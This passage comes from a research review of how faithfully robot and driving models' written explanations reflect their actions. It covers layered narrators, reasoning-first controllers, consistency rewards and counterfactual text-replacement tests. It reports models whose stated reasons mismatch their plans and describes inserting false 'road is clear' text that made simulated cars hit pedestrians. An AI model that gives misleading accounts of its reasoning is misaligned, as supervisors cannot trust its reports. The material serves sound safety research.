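The method in the second row is close to the 2024 log design. The method in the third row usually named the cause but still did worst on false statements. When someone asked why the robot hadn't brought a coffee, the merged answer correctly said that the robot was charging. It then added, incorrectly, that the plan had also been wrong because the robot had skipped the kitchen. An engineer who believed the whole answer would unplug the robot and then look for a fault in the planner.

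This is the best evidence so far that a parallel layer can report causes correctly, but it covers causes the designers expected. The same team wrote the explainers and chose the situations, and the navigation explainer's instructions included a list of possible failures to look for. The causes, such as a connected charger or a blocked route, also left traces in the robot's data. That is probably the main reason even the single language model scored 73% here, while ROS Help Desk scored 18% on a cause that left almost no trace. Nobody tested whether the layer could determine why a neural network had misread an image.

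### Explanations from the camera

A layer that doesn't read the controller can still produce fluent explanations. *Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) describes one built for a small delivery robot. An image-captioning model describes the camera picture. Another network produces a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most affected that network's own output, and the software reduces the heatmap to a short summary. GPT-3.5 Turbo combines the caption and the summary into a sentence that the robot speaks.

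The heatmap comes from a general image-recognition network that has no part in steering, although it looks like a view into the robot's decision. GPT-3.5 isn't given the route either. It is instructed to begin with "I see" and finish with "a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". If the robot announces that it sees two people talking and will go around them to the left, the people come from the camera image, but GPT-3.5 made up the left turn.

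Sotomi and colleagues compared the layer's output with labels for 196 images and found 82% agreement. This tests whether the layer recognises a scene as people would, not whether it correctly explains why the robot turned. They also surveyed 30 students and faculty members who had watched the robot. Of these, 73% said the explanations helped them understand its decisions, and 67% said the explanations increased their trust. The explanations contained no information about the decisions, so the survey measured only how plausible they seemed.

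The robot also made fewer sudden stops with the explanations on when it drove itself, 18 instead of 21, averaged over four runs. Speech alone seems unlikely to have caused this. In the published procedure, the robot changes its path when the software detects a social conflict, and the results list no conflict detections for the runs without explanations. The two conditions therefore probably differed in more than speech, and four runs is also a very small sample.

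*Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025), a doctoral thesis that treats transparency as an independent layer over unchanged behaviour, describes a narrator called RONAR. RONAR combines detected objects and their distances with the robot's joint positions and its history of completed and failed subgoals. A language model adds to the narration whenever the scene, joint positions or current subgoal changes enough. The user can choose short alerts, a plain summary or a debugging mode with all the numbers.

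Walker's team recorded 70 runs of household tasks containing 76 failures, and experts labelled when and why each failure happened. In a study with 24 participants, RONAR's narrations averaged 4.50 out of 5 overall, compared with 1.81 for plain image captions. Participants also tried to find and explain four of the failures. They were faster with RONAR than with raw video and at least as accurate. Adding all the raw sensor data to the video did not improve accuracy.

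This test used the experts' labels, so it comes closer to checking causes than a rating does. However, it scored the participants' answers, and they were given selected video frames as well as the narration. A wrong sentence in the narration would affect the score only if it misled a participant.

### Answers from a formal knowledge base

One way to limit what a language model makes up is to have it only reword facts that a rule-based system has already established. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach using an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relations with rules for drawing conclusions from them. A robot arm and a person together inspect trays of 12 metal cases. After each run, the system records how long the run took, how many inspections it needed and how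 often the robot was unsure. It then applies the rules to conclude, for example, that one run was faster than another or that a run was atypical.

The resulting text is accurate but almost unreadable. The team made 18 runs, all with the same person, and compared every pair, which gave 153 comparisons. At the highest level of detail, a comparison averaged 1,789 words, which a language model cut to 132. The team also measured readability and how similar the short text was to the long one. Similarity averaged 0.79 out of 1 at this level.

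That similarity score counts words and ignores their order. "Run A is faster than run B" and "Run B is faster than run A" contain the same words, so the second would score a perfect 1 as a summary of the first. The ontology may guarantee that the long text is sound, but this test can't show that the language model's summary is sound too. A better measure would still check the summary against the robot's own record. The system compares how runs went, and its record doesn't describe how the arm's vision network decides that a case is damaged.

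### Reading the decision directly

Recording the cause when the robot acts is a simpler way to get it right. *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for construction robots. At each step the robot saves its safety state, its chosen action and the list of safety constraints in force. In one example, a forklift blocks the camera's view, and the robot slows down because visibility confidence has fallen to 0.52, below the required minimum of 0.6.

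If a worker asks why, the software looks up the constraint that fired. If the worker asks why the robot didn't carry on, the software checks which limit carrying on would have broken. A "what if" question takes slightly more work because the software has to build a hypothetical state, such as the worker standing a metre further back, and check it against the same constraints and limits.

On the warehouse truck, this would fix the error about the pallet wrap, because the log would list the laser zone instead of a person. It still could not show whether the reading behind a constraint was correct. If the software computed 0.52 because the lens was dirty, the explanation would still report low visibility and attribute it to the forklift.

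The proposal has had very little testing. The prototype uses a handful of hand-written rules and was run on a simulated sequence of events, without users. Its developers give no accuracy figures. They also reject treating explanation as a separate layer. In their example, the worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift, and the robot switches to a mode for following the worker. The conversation is part of a safety function because it changes what the robot does.

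The rover architecture by Luckcuck and colleagues goes further and sends all of the robot's information through one central module, which contains the explainer and the high-level decision program. Other components may communicate directly only if the central module gets a copy. The decision program uses explicit plans and beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle before waypoint B". When an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C, the explainer can trace the decision back to the plan and the belief that triggered it. Engineers can also mathematically prove some properties of this kind of program's decisions before the rover moves.

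Neural networks still do the image recognition, so the explainer would show that the rover had classified something as an obstacle, but might not show what in the image led to that classification. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built the rover, so there are no test results.

### Fitting simple rules to an opaque controller

Many controllers have no constraints or beliefs to look up. In *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, Yin, Lam and Watson (2026) build a readable imitation of the controller without examining its internals. They choose a range of situations *x*, record the controller's command *u*(*x*) for many examples in that range, and fit if-then rules that reproduce these commands as closely as possible.

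The rules are fuzzy, which means that a condition such as "the obstacle is near" can hold to a degree. Several rules usually apply at once, and the imitation's command is their weighted average:

*û*(*x*) = Σ *ω*ₙ(*x*) *f*ₙ(*x*)

Here *f*ₙ is the command from rule *n*, and *ω*ₙ is how strongly the situation activates that rule. If an obstacle counts as 70% near and 30% far, and the rules for near and far obstacles give turning strengths of 0.5 and 0.1, the combined turning strength is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. A language model then turns the rules into a written report.

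Rules that closely match a controller's individual commands can still produce different motion, because small errors build up as the machine moves. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, rules fitted to a small range of situations matched the controller's commands about 20 times more closely than rules fitted to all situations. But when each set of rules controlled the cart, the pole's angle strayed from its original path by about the same amount. Yin and colleagues therefore added training steps, the last of which also compares the resulting motion. This reduced the error in the angle by about 95%.

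The method was also tested on a neural network that steers a TurtleBot around three obstacles, using 100 local regions on each of four maps. The rules accounted for 74% to 80% of the variation in how sharply the robot turned, compared with 24% to 29% for LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple linear model. The importance the rules gave to each feature, such as distance to the nearest obstacle, had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.67 with that feature's approximate effect on the controller's output.

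This tests the rules against the controller itself, and they outperform every alternative. But they leave a fifth to a quarter of the variation unexplained, which is the kind of mismatch Rudin objects to. They also predict only how much the two wheel speeds differ, not which wheel is faster, so they can explain why the robot turned sharply but not why it turned towards someone.

Yin and colleagues show examples of the written reports but don't score their accuracy. In the pole example, the rules give a force with the same sign as the pole's velocity. The report includes this and also a claim that the force opposes the motion, which isn't in the rules. That claim may be correct for a pole on a moving cart, and the language model may have taken it from background information in its instructions, but a reader can't tell which sentences came from the controller.

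### What the tests compared, and how long the answers took

| Work | What the layer reads | Cases | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues | Logs, optional captions | One competition task | Technical users' ratings |
| Fernández-Becerra and colleagues | Filtered, tamper-proof logs | 3 scenarios | Ratings by people and language models |
| Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana | Logs, sensor checks, code | 7 faults, 5 reports each | Injected faults |
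| Sotomi and colleagues | Camera image | 196 images, 30 people | Image labels, survey answers |
| Walker | Objects, joints, subgoals | 24 people | Ratings, expert failure labels |
| Love and colleagues | Data from each component | 180 explanations per method | Causes set up in advance |
| Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues | Recorded properties of runs | 153 pairs | The longer source text |
| Yin and colleagues | Controller inputs and outputs | 400 local regions | The controller's outputs |

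Only three of these works compared explanations with what had produced the behaviour. ROS Help Desk made the comparison as a secondary measure and scored badly. HEXAR did well at identifying causes at the level of whole components. The fitted rules matched a neural network's commands moderately well, but this was measured before a language model reworded the rules. No test compared the finished sentence with the inner workings of a neural controller.

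Nearly all the designs are too slow for a supervisor who has to prevent a collision, so the differences in speed between them matter less than they might seem to. HEXAR has the fastest measured time, averaging 1.73 seconds on a computer with a consumer graphics card. The warehouse truck travels 2.6 metres in that time, not counting the time it takes someone to ask the question. With a single language model reading all the data, the truck would travel almost 12 metres.

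The camera-based layer averaged about 20 seconds over 88 measurements, with a range of 6 to 51. It ran on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, and sent some of the work over the internet. Sotomi and colleagues think better hardware could bring this below five seconds. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues informally timed their explanations at 10 to 20 seconds, and Walker reports that RONAR's two rounds of summarising make it slow. Looking up a recorded constraint should be much faster, since it needs no language model, but nobody has published a timing for it.

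## Controllers that write their reasons before acting

A parallel explanation layer can describe an action without contributing to it. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, has built such a layer and also a single model that both drives and talks. Its LINGO-1, from September 2023, only commented on the driving. Wayve trained it on recordings of expert drivers describing what they were doing as they drove, and announced that it "can explain the reasoning behind driving actions". A model could learn from those recordings how drivers talk about driving, but not what Wayve's own driving network was computing.

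Wayve called LINGO-1 an open-loop commentator, meaning that its output never reached the steering or the brakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, had earlier reported that it "inserts textual logic between visual perception and action", which would make it a controller that reasons before acting.

LINGO-2, which followed in April 2024, uses one language model to output both a planned trajectory and a commentary. But a network can compute both from the same images without using either one to produce the other. *SimLingo*, a 2025 paper about a driving model, with co-authors from Wayve, warns that a model's answers about a scene may not match its behaviour unless training connects them to actions.

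Later designs are reasoning-first controllers. How the text reaches the action varies, and so does what the action can ignore.

### Text followed by action tokens

*AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) connects written reasons to actions in the simplest way. Its language model receives images from three cameras, a navigation instruction such as "turn left", and the car's speed, acceleration and recent movements. It describes the scene, identifies the important objects, predicts what other road users will do and states a decision. It then adds ten action tokens to the same sequence. Each token stands for one of 2,048 half-second movements, so the ten make a five-second trajectory.

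The network computes each token from everything before it. For the action tokens, this includes the text, but also the images, the instruction and the car's speed. Training scores the model on predicting the written reasons and on predicting the movements. The model could do well on both by learning them as separate tasks, and then the text would have no effect on the actions.

AutoVLA writes its reasons before acting, but most of the reasons it learns from were written after the fact. A much larger model received the camera images and the manoeuvre the human driver had made, then wrote reasons for it. Zhou and colleagues included the manoeuvre because this greatly reduced nonsensical explanations. Human annotators checked 3,000 of the explanations and found 88.8% correct, but they could judge only whether a reason suited the scene, not whether it was the driver's actual reason.

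AutoVLA can also skip the reasons. On average, it takes 1.1 seconds to produce a trajectory without them and 10.5 seconds with them. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 146 metres in 10.5 seconds. A later training stage rewards good trajectories and penalises long reasoning, so the model writes less in simple scenes. This saves time, but decisions that the model treated as routine then have no stated reason, and an accident investigator may well want one.

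### A decoder that reads the text's internal states

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a driving model that writes a short explanation before a separate decoder generates the trajectory. As the language model processes images and text, each of its layers stores intermediate results for every token. The decoder reads the stored results for the images, the car's recent motion and the explanation. It refines random noise over several steps into a sequence of accelerations and curvatures covering about six seconds.

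This is much faster than AutoVLA. On a workstation graphics card, the model writes 40 tokens of reasoning in 70 milliseconds and completes the whole cycle in 99, compared with 29 when it writes nothing. (At the speed measured on a busy Orin, the same 40 tokens would take almost seven seconds.)

The decoder can ignore the explanation because it also has the stored results for the images. Even if it uses the explanation, it may not be relying on the words themselves. The stored result for the word "pedestrian" also contains information from the images, so the decoder could get the pedestrian's exact position from it, although the sentence doesn't mention the position. The same applies to AutoVLA's action tokens. The words therefore give a reader less information than is available to the part of the network that chooses the movement.

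Other designs tie the action even less closely to the written reasons. In *Reasoning-VLA* (2025), a set of learned queries extracts action-related information from the language model's internal features and produces the whole trajectory in one step. *AutoMoT* (2026) lets reasoning and action share information at every layer but run at different rates, so the car doesn't have to wait for a sentence to finish. Its current action may then depend on reasoning about a slightly earlier scene. *AutoMoT* also found that general vision-language models already understand driving scenes well but still need training on driving data to choose actions, so a model's good description of a road is weak evidence that it can drive on it.

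### One vector between language and planning

ORION, another driving model from 2025, has a narrower connection between its language model and its separate planner. The language model condenses what it has processed into a single planning vector, a list of numbers that the planner turns into a trajectory. Zhou and colleagues say this kind of planner produces more feasible trajectories but adds complexity and computation.

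Everything ORION's language model contributes has to pass through the single vector, as in a concept bottleneck. Unlike a concept bottleneck's, the vector's numbers have no names. The language model can fill the vector with information from the camera images and leave out everything it wrote. If it writes "cyclist ahead, slowing" while the vector encodes only the curve of the lane, the car will follow the lane without slowing, and nobody could detect the mismatch by reading the vector.

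### What writing reasons does for performance

Writing reasons can improve driving, but the benefit depends on the training data and the scene. On one of Zhou and colleagues' datasets, models trained with reasons did no better than models trained only on actions when there were fewer than 50,000 examples, but did better with more. Their model, AutoVLA, completed 57.7% of the tests on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, compared with 54.6% for ORION and 33.1% for the best listed system without a language model. These systems differ in many other ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of writing reasons.

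*Alpamayo-R1* reports a cleaner comparison, in which the same base model learned from the same driving clips with and without reasons. The researchers measured the average distance between the human driver's path and the best of six predicted trajectories. In difficult scenes, this was 0.99 metres for the version that output only trajectories and 0.87 metres for the one that also wrote reasons. A third version, which wrote only short manoeuvre labels such as "gentle decelerate", scored 0.93 metres, so about half of the improvement came from naming the manoeuvre without giving a reason.

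The researchers also let the model control a simulated car in 75 demanding scenarios. It left the road in 11% of them when it wrote reasons and 17% when it didn't. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper presents as a 25% reduction. The margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so this could easily be chance. A score that leaves out close encounters caused by others hardly changed, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres between incidents. NVIDIA tested the model on city streets too, where it drove without human intervention.

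Writing out reasons before acting may not be worthwhile in simple scenes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *AdaThinkDrive* that it often adds computation there without improving decisions.

Some planners improve without writing anything. In *Learning to Explain While Planning*, Ye, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a planner with penalties for breaking six driving rules, such as keeping a safe distance and staying within the speed limit. On a set of hard simulated scenarios, its collision-avoidance score rose from 87.0 to 92.1, though on a broader set its overall score fell slightly because it made less progress. A side component reports how strongly each rule bears on the current trajectory. This component is a parallel explanation layer because it doesn't alter the trajectory. The rules affect the planner only during training. A high collision reading therefore means that a small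 change to the trajectory would noticeably reduce the collision penalty, not that the rule made the car swerve.

Better driving also doesn't show that the written reasons are faithful. Training a network to write about pedestrians might help it detect them sooner, and it could then use its improved vision to drive without relying on the text.

### Reasoning that never becomes text

If the benefit comes from the intermediate computation, that computation may not need to be in words. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is a poor medium for controlling a robot's movements. One step of a written plan can cover many separate stretches of movement, so it gives little guidance about the next stretch, and words convey precise geometry poorly.

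Their model instead produces a small set of vectors, called continuous thoughts, and uses them as an input when generating the robot's movements. During training, a second copy of the model must also predict the correct movements from the same vectors. This is meant to make the vectors usable by other models. However, the copy is far from independent, because its parameters are a running average of the original's.

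Wu and colleagues tested the model on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that changes the objects, layout, wording or goal of robot tasks. Average success was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a leading robot model. Most of the gain came from tasks with moved objects (39.3% vs. 26.8%) and tasks with changed goals (37.1% vs. 24.8%), which a robot can't pass by replaying a memorised movement. On two real robots, average success on subtasks was 40.4% and 26.3% higher than with π0.5. The main comparison doesn't include a version of the same model that writes its reasons in words, so it doesn't show that vectors work better than text.

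The part of the model that generates movement still receives the camera images, so it could bypass these vectors too. People can't read the vectors, so a developer who wanted an explanation from such a robot would have to train another component to translate them into sentences. That translator would be a parallel explanation layer, though possibly a good one, since it would translate something the robot actually uses.

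### Training the text and the movement to agree

Developers who keep written reasons can train the model to act in line with them. NVIDIA's researchers did this for Alpamayo with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards. One reward came from another model, which graded each explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation. A second came from a program that converted the trajectory into manoeuvres, such as braking or steering left, and checked whether they matched those in the explanation. A third penalised unsafe trajectories.

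| Rewards used | Explanation grade | Text agrees with movement | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 62% | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Explanation quality | 4.5 | 53% | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Quality and agreement | 4.5 | 85% | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Quality, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 83% | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the explanations raised their grades but made them worse guides to what the car would do. This is a measured example of Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Adding the agreement reward made the explanations better guides than they had been before the quality reward. Most of the drop in close encounters came with the safety reward, which applies to the trajectory rather than the text.

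Agreement between what the model writes and what it does doesn't show that the writing influenced the action. The model can earn the reward by braking because it wrote "brake", or by writing "brake" because it is already about to brake. The check also covers only the manoeuvre, not the reason given for it, so a car that slows for a red light and writes "slowing for the cyclist" passes.

### Useful reasons and faithful reasons

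*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from *functional* reasoning, which only has to improve the robot's decisions. In the paper's example, a fallen tree blocks the lane. The model writes that the next lane is clear and that the road markings allow a lane change, and the car changes lanes. If this reasoning is faithful, removing the tree from the image should make the car continue straight. A model that was only copying the car in front might change lanes anyway, and its reasoning could look just as good.

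The researchers took two saved versions of Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in the same family, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations for 200 driving scenes differed in substance and whether each suited the scene. The researchers separately calculated which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

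Better explanations were only weakly linked to better trajectories, which is not what one would expect if the text guided the driving. Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the newer version gave the better explanation, but it also improved when neither explanation suited the scene and when the annotator preferred the older version's explanation. When the two versions gave similar explanations, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether or not those explanations suited the scene.

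Foutter and colleagues call the result inconclusive, which seems right, because they had one annotator and only 200 scenes divided into six categories. A correlation also can't settle the question, because better perception alone could improve both the network's text and its driving.

### Five checks and what they prove

Foutter and colleagues then define an ideal in which the model reasons in a strict chain. From the observation *o* it writes a scene description *z*₁, from that a justification *z*₂, from that a named manoeuvre *z*₃, and from that it computes the trajectory *a*:

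*p*(*a*, *z* | *o*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *o*) *p*(*z*₂ | *z*₁) *p*(*z*₃ | *z*₂) *p*(*a* | *z*₃)

Each step depends only on the one before it. If someone replaced "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car would have to turn right, because the camera image could affect the trajectory only through that step.

No usable car could meet this standard literally. The words "Yield, lane keeping" do not specify the curve of the road or the distance to the crossing, so a planner given only those words would leave the road at the first bend. The planner that Foutter and colleagues trained still uses the image to compute the trajectory. The chain is therefore best understood as an ideal for comparison.

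Replacing text during training is also impractical, so they check finished outputs for consistency instead. Five pairs have to match:

- the scene description and the camera image
- the justification and the scene description
- the named manoeuvre and the justification
- the trajectory and the named manoeuvre
- the trajectory and the justification

Each check scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is the product of all five, so a single mismatch makes it 0.

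Given a perfect judge, a faithful model provably scores 1 on all five checks, so an output that fails any check did not come from a faithful model. Faithful here means that the model produces each step in the chain from the previous one, so neighbouring steps match. The justification and the trajectory aren't neighbours, but they also match, because the justification can affect the trajectory only through the named manoeuvre.

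The argument assumes that if one step is produced from another, the two will be consistent. Suppose a truck computed its movement entirely from its text but had learned to accelerate whenever it wrote "stop". The check between manoeuvre and trajectory would fail. A failed check therefore shows that something is wrong, but not whether the controller ignores the text or misuses it.

Foutter and colleagues state that passing the five checks is not sufficient, because a model can write a fully consistent account while computing its action some other way. A parallel explanation layer could also pass all five. Given the camera image and the planned trajectory, it could describe the scene, name the manoeuvre that the trajectory shows and write a justification to fit. The reasons used to train their planner came from almost exactly this procedure. Google's Gemini model received the camera image with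 the driven path drawn on it, a plan view of the path and a chart of the car's speed. It was instructed to explain the manoeuvre by referring only to the scene, not to any of these inputs.

### Rewarding consistent reasons

To use the checks in training, Foutter and colleagues built a critic named Pinocchio, a small vision-language model that estimates the probability that each pair matches. They trained it on 40,000 examples, some with inserted contradictions, and used Gemini to label them all. Four people also labelled 100 examples, and Gemini's labels matched the majority's on 87% to 95% of them, depending on the check. On new examples, the critic's accuracy, with matches and mismatches weighted equally, was 87% overall and 78% on its weakest check, which compares the justification with the scene description.

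The planner's reward is the sum of the logarithms of the critic's five probabilities, minus the path error in metres, plus a term for correct formatting. Because of the logarithms, one clear contradiction lowers the reward sharply. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum of the logarithms is about −0.5. If one probability drops to 0.01, the sum is about −5.0, which lowers the reward as much as an extra 4.5 metres of average path error.

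Starting from the same planner, they compared this reward with several others on about 20,000 scenes recorded in Germany. The training scenes came from the United States.

| What the training rewarded | Passed all five checks | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before reinforcement learning) | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| Similarity to reference reasoning | 57.5% | 4.28 m |
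| Reasons that make the model surer of its path | 25.0% | 5.55 m |
| Greater confidence with its own reasons than with swapped ones | 43.9% | 4.20 m |
| Critic's checks and accurate path | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The paper's headline gains in faithfulness of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences, from 57.5% and 43.4% to 61.4%. On American scenes the lead over the runner-up was smaller, 64.8% to 62.4%. These gains were in consistency, which the paper's own proof separates from faithfulness. Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the results, so the planner had learned to meet standards close to the judge's. The runner-up did better on the two checks that depend most on the scene, while the critic's advantage came from trajectories that fitted the stated manoeuvre and justification. Nearly four in ten of the best planner's outputs still failed at least one check.

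The reward that used swapped reasons comes closest to addressing whether the planner's reasons affect its trajectory. It favours the planner being more confident in its trajectory when given its own reasons than when given reasons for a different manoeuvre. This barely improved consistency compared with rewarding an accurate path alone. It may have increased the text's influence on the trajectory, but the five checks can't measure that.

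### Hazards added to ordinary scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, so they had Gemini add a hazard to each of 66 of the German scenes, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text identified the hazard and planned a response, whether the trajectory responded sensibly, and whether the text and trajectory matched.

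The planner trained with the critic met the combined standard in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo-1.5 in 4.6%. This is the paper's 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness, but it amounts to about five scenes against three, a difference that could be luck. The planner's trajectory responded properly in 31.8% of scenes, compared with 24.2% for the version trained only on path accuracy and 15.4% for Alpamayo-1.5. These results are somewhat better evidence of an improvement. None of the models was trained on AI-generated images, and no car or simulator carried out the planned trajectories.

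The planner's text fully identified the hazard and gave a sensible response in only 12 scenes (18.2%), while its trajectory responded properly in 21. So in at least nine scenes, the trajectory responded properly although the text was missing, vague or wrong. Some of the vague text may still have influenced the movement, but we would expect this pattern if information from the image reached the trajectory without passing through the text.

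The opposite mismatch, in which the text is more cautious than the plan, is more dangerous for a supervisor who relies on the text. In a scene with an added cyclist, the version trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without braking.

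## Experiments that change the stated reason and watch the action

A model's text and actions can agree without either influencing the other, so researchers have to change the text to find out whether it affects the actions. Several groups did this in 2026 and seemed to reach opposite conclusions about the same driving model.

### Replacing the text and nothing else

Suppose the warehouse truck has a reasoning-first controller. When the camera shows a person in the aisle, the controller writes "person crossing, stop" and plans a trajectory that ends 2.25 metres ahead. An engineer then replaces that sentence with "aisle clear, continue", keeps the image, speed and instruction the same, and has the controller plan again. If the new trajectory continues down the aisle, the text influences the movement. If it still ends after 2.25 metres, the other inputs were enough to produce the stop.

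The experiment is informative only for controllers that take the text as an input, which rules out parallel explanation layers.

A trajectory can also change for reasons unrelated to what the new text means. Some decoders start from random noise, so two runs on identical inputs will differ unless the engineer fixes the noise. The software that inserts the text might also disturb the model. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *VLADriveBench* by reinserting each model's own text the same way as the false text. The predicted paths moved by less than 2 millimetres.

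A network may also react to unfamiliar wording. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, therefore also inserted a paraphrase that kept the original meaning. They measured the effect of an edit as

*D*(*a*ₑ, *a*) − *D*(*a*ₚ, *a*)

Here *a* is the path the model plans from its own text, *a*ₑ the path from the edited text, *a*ₚ the path from the paraphrase, and *D* the average distance between two paths. If a false sentence moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the change in meaning accounts for the remaining 0.6 metres.

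These controls guard against false positives, but they can't reveal that an experiment missed a real effect. If the inserted text never reached the part of the network that plans the path, neither the altered text nor the reinserted original would change the path. A study that finds no effect therefore also needs a case in which inserted text visibly changes the same model's planned path.

### ORION's text matches its driving without guiding it

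Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in CARLA, a driving simulator. They first measured how often each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched what it did next. ORION's intentions and actions matched most often, 74% to 100% of the time depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. The match rate fell to 40% for Alpamayo-R1 close to crossing pedestrians, and to 13% for Alpamayo 1.5 when it was 10 to 20 metres behind a stopped car. Much of the mismatch came from timing, because the Alpamayo models braked early and then crawled while their stated intention was still to slow down.

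The content of ORION's explanations was poor, although they look the most trustworthy on these figures alone. With a pedestrian in its lane, ORION described things that weren't there in 50% to 72% of cases, and 14.3% of the 126 outputs that researchers inspected by hand contradicted themselves.

The researchers then replaced ORION's text when the street was empty. One replacement was text that ORION had written when it braked.

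| Text inserted | Change in predicted distance after 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| ORION's own text from a braking moment | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | +0.19 m |
| Red light, stop | +0.22 m |
| Road clear, accelerate | +0.17 m |

The inserted text affects ORION's path regardless of what it means. Shuffling the words made the text meaningless but didn't change its effect, and a single meaningless word worked better than either the original or the shuffled text. The text from the braking moment had recommended maintaining speed. When the researchers let the inserted text influence whole runs, the pedestrian warning raised the average speed from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second.

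The inserted words evidently shift ORION's planning vector in ways unrelated to their meaning. ORION's text and driving match well because both depend on the same camera images. Its developers trained it on data from CARLA, so unfamiliar images can't explain the result. Although ORION is built as a reasoning-first controller, readers learn no more from its text about the cause of an action than they would from a parallel layer's caption.

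### Alpamayo 1.5 and a false "road is clear"

Alpamayo 1.5's predicted path changed with the meaning of the sentence. On the same empty street, a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian shortened the path predicted for the next two seconds by 0.35 metres, and one about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A sentence telling the model to accelerate lengthened the path by 0.08 metres. On a second, suburban route, the corresponding changes were −0.33, −0.33 and +0.23 metres.

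Small changes add up when the same false sentence is repeated each time the car replans. After 5.9 seconds of a false sentence about a stationary car, the self-driving car was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On the suburban route, the unmodified model got stuck in all four runs, writing about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. It finished all four runs when the acceleration text was inserted.

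Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles on the simulated road and kept inserting a statement that the road was clear. Without the inserted text, the car stopped every time.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the curb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | None |

The results for the two pedestrian positions could easily differ by chance, but the difference between the pedestrians and the car is probably real. That difference fits the researchers' explanation that text can override the camera only when the obstacle is not visually prominent.

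NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on recordings of real roads, so CARLA's images probably weaken its vision and make it rely more on the text than it would in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits. The researchers also supplied the false sentence, whereas in traffic the model would have to make the mistake itself. But pedestrians who are hard to see are the ones a model might leave out of its text, so a wrong sentence and a weak image would tend to occur together.

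### Five edits to four models

Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested the same three models and AutoVLA on recordings of real driving. They deleted each model's text, replaced it with meaningless filler, rewrote its decision ("nudge left" became "nudge right"), negated the decision using a fixed template, or inserted a decision from another scene. For comparison, they blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved.

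The table shows how much more each edit changed the action than a paraphrase did, as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras. The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes.

| Model | Deleted | Filler | Rewritten | Negated | From another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| ORION | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% |
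| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% |

Removing the text changes AutoVLA's and ORION's actions more than making it false does. Changing the stated decision altered ORION's path no more than a paraphrase did, which agrees with the Uber experiments despite different methods and images. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on a second set of scenes. Its actions seem to depend more on having some text before the action tokens than on the content of that text.

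In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the text changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did, while all three kinds of false decision changed it substantially. One plausible explanation is that the text usually repeats what the planner already gets from the cameras, and affects the path only when the two disagree.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled, because even the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 was 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since a car that loses all its cameras may plan almost any path. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the planned path 2.1 metres further than paraphrasing it did. Many traffic lanes are about 3.5 metres wide, so an error of that size could cause a collision.

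### Stated left, driven right

The same researchers also checked unedited outputs. Whenever a model's text committed it to moving left or right, they looked at which side its planned path ended on.

AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo 1.5 matched in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. The median sideways distance between the endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths was 1 centimetre for Alpamayo 1.5 and 7.06 metres for AutoVLA.

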